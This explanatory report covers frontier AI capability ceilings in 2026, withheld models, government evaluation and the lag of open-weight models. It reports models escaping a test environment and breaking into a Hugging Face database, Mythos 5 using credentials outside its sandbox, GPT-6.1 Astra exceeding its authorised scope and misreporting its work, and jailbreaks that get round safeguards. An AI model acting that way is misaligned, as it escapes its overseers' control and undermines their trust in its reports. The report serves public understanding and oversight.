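# Capability Ceilings of Frontier AI Models and Whether Governments Monitor Them

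## What is a capability ceiling, and who gets to see it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and during 2026 two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, withheld some of their strongest models from the general public or sold the public a version with certain abilities blocked. People outside the companies may therefore not know how capable the best models are. Several governments now monitor frontier capabilities, but only partially and mostly by agreement with the developers, and little is published.

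In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, known until autumn 2026 as CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models under voluntary agreements. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not disclose the document or the metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The level of cyber ability at which a model falls under Executive Order 14409 is classified.

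The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Monitoring in the EU and California depends on legal requirements as well as companies' goodwill. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets its obligations in both places, for risks from cyber offence to loss of control.

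### What the term means

A capability ceiling is the highest capability of any existing model, whether or not the public can use it. It rises whenever a developer trains a more capable model. The term as used here is separate from the dispute among AI researchers over whether progress will reach a limit.

It also differs from the best model on public sale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026) reports that one was GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, and that OpenAI described the other as "an even more capable pre-release model". By OpenAI's own account, then, anyone judging the state of the art by its products that month would have underestimated it.

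The ceiling differs by field, since a model can lead in mathematics and trail in biology. No one can see all of it. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it claimed the model had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world, but that comparison can hardly have included the models its rivals were training at the time.

The gap between the ceiling and the models on the public market matters because, as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) argued, dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. The first people who could notice them are those who handle the model before release.

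### From the training run to open weights

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, staff train, test and use the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it, so everyone who controls these moves belongs to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

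That division suits a developer, but we need to split the last stage to show who can observe a model's abilities, because a government tester, a chosen partner, a paying customer and someone who downloads the weights all see different things.

During training, almost the only people who can observe a model are the developer's own staff. OpenAI made a limited exception in November 2026, when it admitted four outside organisations as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can get model checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), source code, training data and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), and Apollo can also access some unreleased models.

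On paper, that is far more than any customer can see. Critics think it falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Publication is also limited. Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

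All four assessments cover the safeguards around a model and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. None of the four organisations is tasked with reporting how capable OpenAI's models are. For tracking the ceiling, that matters more than the terms of the assessments.

Internal deployment extends access to the company's employees, who may let the model reach the broader internet, the company's messaging system and its code, according to the same November account in ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Practical use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Employees ran into new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Evidence like this comes from weeks of real work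 with the model, and outsiders get it only if the developer publishes it.

When governments test models, they usually do so between internal use and release. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes CAISSI as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. Anthropic said the British institute had a brief initial window to test the safeguards on its June models. Testers at this stage can try things that customers are not allowed to, but the developer decides which version they test and for how long.

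Trusted partners are organisations that a developer chooses to give a model to before, or instead of, releasing it more widely. From April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to about 150 of them under Project Glasswing, and TechSpot reports that the partners found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. This is evidence of the model's ability, but it covers only one skill, and outsiders cannot inspect the systems where the flaws were found.

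Once a model goes on public sale, anyone can test it, but only with the developer's safeguards in place. Many developers never take the last step, which is to publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, retrain it and remove its refusals without asking permission. This gives outsiders their fullest view of what the model can do, and the developer cannot undo the release. Anthropic had kept its weights private, so it could disable both of its newest models for every customer on 12 June 2026, after the US government directed it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

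### What a model can do and what its users can get

Safeguards are the classifiers, refusals and access rules that limit what users can obtain from a model without changing its underlying ability. The two models that Anthropic switched off in June are an example. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic says the underlying model is the same, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported this on the day of the launch.

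When someone sends Fable 5 a request, separate AI systems called classifiers check it for signs of misuse involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor. If a classifier flags the request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and that in the rest Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5.

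Mythos 5 is the same system with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for a small number of life scientists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. The capabilities available to users therefore depend on the type of access they have.

When Anthropic tested Fable 5's ability to attack computer systems, with classifiers set to block requests outright, the model made no progress on the tasks. An outsider running the same test would record a zero, even though Anthropic says the unblocked version of the model leads the world in this field. Anthropic set the biology classifiers to catch most requests, including harmless ones, so an outsider testing biology would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

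Users can also regain a blocked ability through a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing or sequencing requests to get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. Anthropic offered rewards to outside testers, who found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In a partner's test, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These results are good evidence that the safeguards are robust, but UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in its short testing window, and Anthropic concedes that preventing them completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Anthropic said the directive of 12 June arose from the government's concern about a possible method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and described the problem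 as narrow.

A government that wants to know what could go wrong therefore needs the results for the model with its safeguards off. Developers have such versions. According to Transformer, researchers often evaluate "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the released product.

### How testers put a figure on ability

The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. People in the field also use the term "evals", which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes as a fixed set of tasks or environments with defined criteria for judging the responses. OpenAI tracks results across model generations. Benchmarks make models easy to compare until the best ones solve nearly every task. After that, the score no longer separates those models and is little help in locating the ceiling.

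A time horizon instead measures ability in hours of human work. Researchers time skilled people on tasks of many different lengths, then have the model attempt the same tasks. The model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

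Both kinds of figure depend on elicitation, the effort of prompting, tools and computing time that testers spend to bring out a model's best performance. According to Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, letting the models keep notes in files while they played the card game *Slay the Spire* improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A comparison without the notes would have understated the gap between the two models. Poor elicitation can hide much more than that. While preparing GPT-4, OpenAI found that the base model, not yet trained to follow instructions, was so awkward to use that outside experts struggled to bring out the behaviour they were looking for. A capability score is best read as a minimum. The model can do at least this well when testers put in that much effort, provided the tasks had not leaked into its training data.

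Most of what the public learns about such tests comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, usually at release. System cards can be very detailed, but the developer decides what to include and may never write one for a model it doesn't release.

### Two earlier delays

Developers held models back well before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but published only a small version. It cited "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, leaving time between them to study the risks. Six months after the announcement, it wrote that it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of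 the version already released could change that plan.

In November 2019 OpenAI published the weights of the full GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. But people in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so delaying GPT-2's release no longer kept the public from using the biggest models.

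OpenAI held back the whole of GPT-4 and said nothing about it in public until it was ready. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, a wait of about seven months, though OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) describes six months of safety work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) compares an early version with few safeguards, "GPT-4-early", with the released one, "GPT-4-launch". It often uses the early version to describe the risks, because that version showed what the model would do with minimal mitigation. More than 50 outside experts helped to probe the model during the wait. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, did a preliminary check on whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart existed at the time.

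## Which top models have been held back, and what could they do?

GPT-2 and GPT-4 both reached the public after a delay of some months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls it the first model since GPT-2 to start out with no public release, though even GPT-2 had a small public version from the first day. OpenAI and Google also restricted or shelved models in the following months.

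| Model | Date (2026) | Who got access | Developer's stated reason | Comparable model for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, and about 150 more from 2 June | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | June: Fable 5, with cyber and biology abilities blocked |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | A small number of trusted partners | Ability in cybersecurity and biology | Same day: Fable 5, the same model with those abilities blocked |
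| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | A small group of partners | A request from the US government | July: the model itself |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August (first warning) | No customers until 3 September | Possible, later confirmed, "Critical" cyber ability | 3 September: the model itself, with restrictions on cyber use |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | No customers | Weak at staying within its authorised scope | 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra |
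| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | A restricted group at first | – | – |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 6 October | No customers; OpenAI published the manuscripts | – | – |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Selected security customers | "Critical" cyber ability | GPT-6 Astra, weaker on most cyber tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Vetted organisations | Ability in cybersecurity and biology | Same day: Fable 5.2, with those abilities blocked |

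### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Early signs in training pointed to a very capable model, and according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal alignment review before letting employees use it widely. Anthropic had never held such a review before.

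Anthropic reports that in the tests that followed, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for withholding the model, but said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require the decision. A company with the same results and the same rulebook could therefore have released the model.

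Instead Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, whose members could use the model only for cybersecurity. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a second group of about 150 partners from more than 15 countries, which is the group meant by the figure of 150 often given in accounts of the project. The 10,000 or more flaws credited to the partners were found by the first 50 or so.

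Anthropic had found thousands more flaws in its own searches. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers have patched both flaws, which supports Anthropic's account of them. The totals are harder to check because, for many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later that it already knew the details.

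Cybersecurity was the exception among the risks Anthropic assessed. The company judged the risk of catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons to be low. For novel weapons, it expected the risk to stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. It also concluded that the model could not speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, which is the threshold in its policy, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

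On 2 June Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Fable 5 was on sale within ten days of that statement.

### What outside testers measured

The best independent evidence on Mythos Preview comes from UK AISI, which tested it before the launch. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

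Each challenge tests a single skill, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In each attempt, models could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that they read and write. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

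The model failed on AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the industrial part. Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

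A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, matching Mythos Preview's April result.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The completion of "Cooling Tower", which no model had managed before, is better evidence that the newer checkpoint of the same model was stronger. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

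AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber work, using a set of narrower tasks and a stricter success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which AISI estimates take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, which is low by current standards. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how far beyond the top of its scale the model might go.

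METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons mainly on software tasks, put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", or about two working days for a skilled person, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software work has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's own tasks and a slightly different set of models gave a similar rate, which makes the speed of the trend more credible than any one model's score.

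### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

In the June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes their underlying model as the most capable it had ever trained. Mythos 5 went first to Glasswing members. By 30 June, the Commerce Department had lifted the export order that took both models offline, Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

Anthropic has since widened access to the version with fewer safeguards. On 6 October it moved the Glasswing members into a larger Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers that security teams can apply for. A similar programme covers life scientists. When Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, even business customers outside the cyber programme could use it indirectly, through a product that scans their code for flaws.

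Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity. Its main evidence is an in-house test, CVE Rediscovery, in which a model searches for 1,829 flaws that are already public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the new model scored 89.6% and its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 78.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. On a second cyber test, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 was just under nine percentage points.

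However, Anthropic states in a footnote to the announcement that Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on the company's other cyber evaluations, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). So by November, an ordinary commercial model had nearly the same cyber ability beneath its safeguards as the model reserved for vetted users. The two were even closer in protein design, where Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, without safeguards, scored 82.6%.

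An outside user, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, saw a larger difference. He said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in successive searches for flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic all year, and his praise came with the launch, but he was describing real software, where each round of searching had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI, METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release.

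### GPT-5.6, Astra and the Daybreak programme

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released the model more widely in July. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Associated Press, 2026) says that President Trump requested the limited preview. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) says that Altman reportedly told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". This was the only restriction in the table that a developer attributed to a government, and the gap before the public got the same model was among the shortest.

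OpenAI was using GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, internally by 1 August, when it published mathematical results from the model. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra's cyber abilities had reached "Critical", a level in the company's safety framework.

After more tests, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) summarizes the level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This is the developer's own finding on its own scale. It goes beyond what AISI's tests of Mythos Preview could establish, since AISI had no defended network to test on.

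Two days later OpenAI released Astra and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. In April, Anthropic had kept a model from the public because of its exceptional cyber ability. OpenAI instead relied on protections around Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) says these include stricter isolation, monitoring and checkpoint encryption.

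Security professionals who need more than the public version allows can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's restricted-access programme. Its Blue tier is for defenders, and its Red tier is for authorised offensive work, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. On 5 November OpenAI gave selected Red customers a dedicated model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated "Critical". The company says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse the request, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If so, Astra's performance, even without its safeguards, understates what OpenAI's best model can do in this field.

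OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla classed as high severity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* also reports working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Mozilla's classification is an outside check on the Firefox result, but the Linux figures are OpenAI's own. TechCrunch, as summarized by The Vanguard USA, describes the same 948 as potential issues.

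OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September for a different reason. It said the model was not as good as it wanted at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Those problems concern the model's conduct and give no reason to think it was much more capable than the Astra already on sale. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November, after OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and then resumed with the models cut off from the internet.

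Anthropic tested its models for a similar fault in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Compared with its predecessors, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

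Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first. Anthropic's November comparison of leading models includes scores for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, but not for Argon.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

Partners in Glasswing or Daybreak can try the restricted models, but OpenAI has also published mathematical work by models that no customer could use. In February it ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that asks for complete proofs in specialised fields. In May an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a decades-old claim about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

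The 1 August results came from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten solutions, or substantial steps towards solutions, to long-standing open problems. OpenAI said that there had been no progress on the main question in each for at least ten years, and that each result cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Astra went on sale a month later.

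A proof is unusually good evidence of what a withheld model can do, because a mathematician can check it without access to the model. OpenAI also published versions of the proofs with the August results in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step. But the proofs don't show how often the model fails. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

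On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. The ten from August were a selection, so the two totals do not measure progress over those two months. But even if only the machine-checked October results hold up, an unreleased model was producing original mathematics in bulk.

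Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). A research version of Claude took 11 days to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic says that in November a team of 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2, a later public model, did it in 30 hours, though this is only a rough comparison between the two models.

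### The cryptography findings

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a model that is good at mathematics may find weaknesses in it. In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found improved attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a new digital-signature standard, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. Willison puts the cost at $100,000 in tokens.

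Anthropic made the larger announcement on 30 November, when it published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography with results from Claude models it had not released. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some problems about lattices seem hard even for quantum computers. Two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. Governments and companies are adopting these standards because future quantum computers could break much of today's encryption.

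One paper contains a quantum algorithm whose running time on some of the underlying problems grows more slowly with key length than that of any other known method, but it becomes faster only at key sizes far beyond any in use. At real sizes, Anthropic says it is "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist" (quoted in News, *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption*, 2026). Anthropic tried and failed to turn it into a practical attack. The company still considers both standards among the strongest available, though the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

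The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, largely agreed. It estimated that breaking today's standards this way would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The panel expects others to improve the attack soon but does not know whether any improvement could make it practical. Anthropic had shown drafts to several members in advance, and it published machine-checked proofs for others to examine.

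Rumours of a breakthrough had circulated for days before the papers appeared, and some readers felt misled. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm, called the release a "nothingburger". Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, thought the research very significant but asked why Anthropic had let the fear build up. The complaint about publicity is fair. But the result is evidence of capability whether or not anyone can use it against a bank, because unreleased models contributed something new to a field that specialists had studied closely for years.

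On 2 December, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA reports that the White House and the companies repeated that assessment on 3 December, after a meeting on other AI commitments.

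The NSA sounded more worried in its own notice on 2 December. It called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam argues in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two statements concern different questions. Well-implemented encryption is safe today, but adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later, so organisations that must keep secrets for decades have to act well before an attack becomes practical.

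A US official said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from those in the Anthropic papers, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not say which companies had reported the discovery, and the agencies have not named the systems affected. Cryptographers have no means of judging it, though they could examine Anthropic's result within hours of its release.

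## Does a restricted model show what everyone will have later?

A restricted model matters to people who will never get to use it mainly as a forecast of what other models will be able to do. If one company's model can take over a network in April, other companies' models may be able to do so by summer, and anyone may be able to download one that can by the end of the year. Anthropic planned Project Glasswing around this inference, and enough time has passed since Mythos Preview to check it.

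### How an ability spreads

A restricted model can prove that an ability exists, as Mythos Preview did when it took over AISI's simulated company network. But such a result helps forecast what everyone will have later only if it came from the model itself. If it took an enormous computing budget, or specialists guiding every step, other people will need those things too.

Rival developers then have to match the result. They probably can if it came from general improvements in training, which all the large companies are pursuing, but may not be able to if it came from private data or a technique one company keeps secret. Events in 2026 supported this part of the argument. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the simulated attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber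 evaluation* reports that AISI saw this as a sign that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. By late July, four closed models on public sale had finished the attack.

The next stage is a public version with safeguards. The developer has to trust the safeguards, and the safeguards have to block the dangerous ability without weakening the model's other abilities. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 met both conditions two months after the Mythos announcement, but Fable 5's buyers did not get the hacking skill that had made Anthropic cautious.

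That skill reaches everyone only through open-weight models. A developer must have the computing power to train such a model and choose to publish it. The strongest candidates in 2026 came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.

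The forecast also depends on how the followers catch up. If they rely heavily on distillation, which means training on many of a stronger model's answers, they will find it hard to copy a model that only 50 organisations can query. The Decoder, a news site, suggested distillation as a possible reason why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits. Publicly available American models keep their cyber safeguards on, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about attacking computers. This is only a hypothesis about Kimi K3, but if it is right, delays measured on publicly sold models will underestimate the delays for restricted ones.

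### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of three months.

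The main British estimate of how far open models lag in cyber skills comes from AISI's July paper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It puts less weight on the longer attacks because it has few of them, and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as a lack of hacking skill.

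The overall lag Epoch measured grew slightly, while the cyber lag AISI measured shrank. The measurements also disagree on whether open models are further behind in cyber than in other fields. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to a December model overall and to a February model on cyber tasks, so it lagged less in cyber. Epoch's figures suggest the opposite. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, compared with the four months Epoch had found overall. These are different models and tests, and a single estimate for all abilities would hide a good deal of variation.

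A lag can also mislead when read as a countdown to open models matching today's best. Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, so closing an 8-point gap at that pace should take between six and seven months, but the measured lag is four months. The figures differ because the lag is measured from the date when a closed model first reached the open model's current level, whereas the gap in points compares the open model with today's best, which may have just jumped ahead.

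yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from June, using an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5, was already on 60. Someone waiting for an open model as good as Fable 5 could not assume that it would take 3.4 months.

AISI similarly warned that its July estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The open models it tested were catching up with closed models from February or earlier, before those jumps.

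### One result, from April to October

AISI's simulated attack, "The Last Ones", offers a fairly clean test of how soon open-weight models catch up with restricted ones. Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model should match that result between early August and early November 2026.

| Model | Release or announcement (2026) | Who can use it | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
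|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Paying customers | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Selected partners | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | Paying customers | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Anyone, open weights | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Anyone, once Moonshot published the weights | 17 | 1 |

The first open-weight success came early. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on 23 July that Kimi K3 had finished the attack once in ten attempts. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later released them. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. AISI had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview in April.

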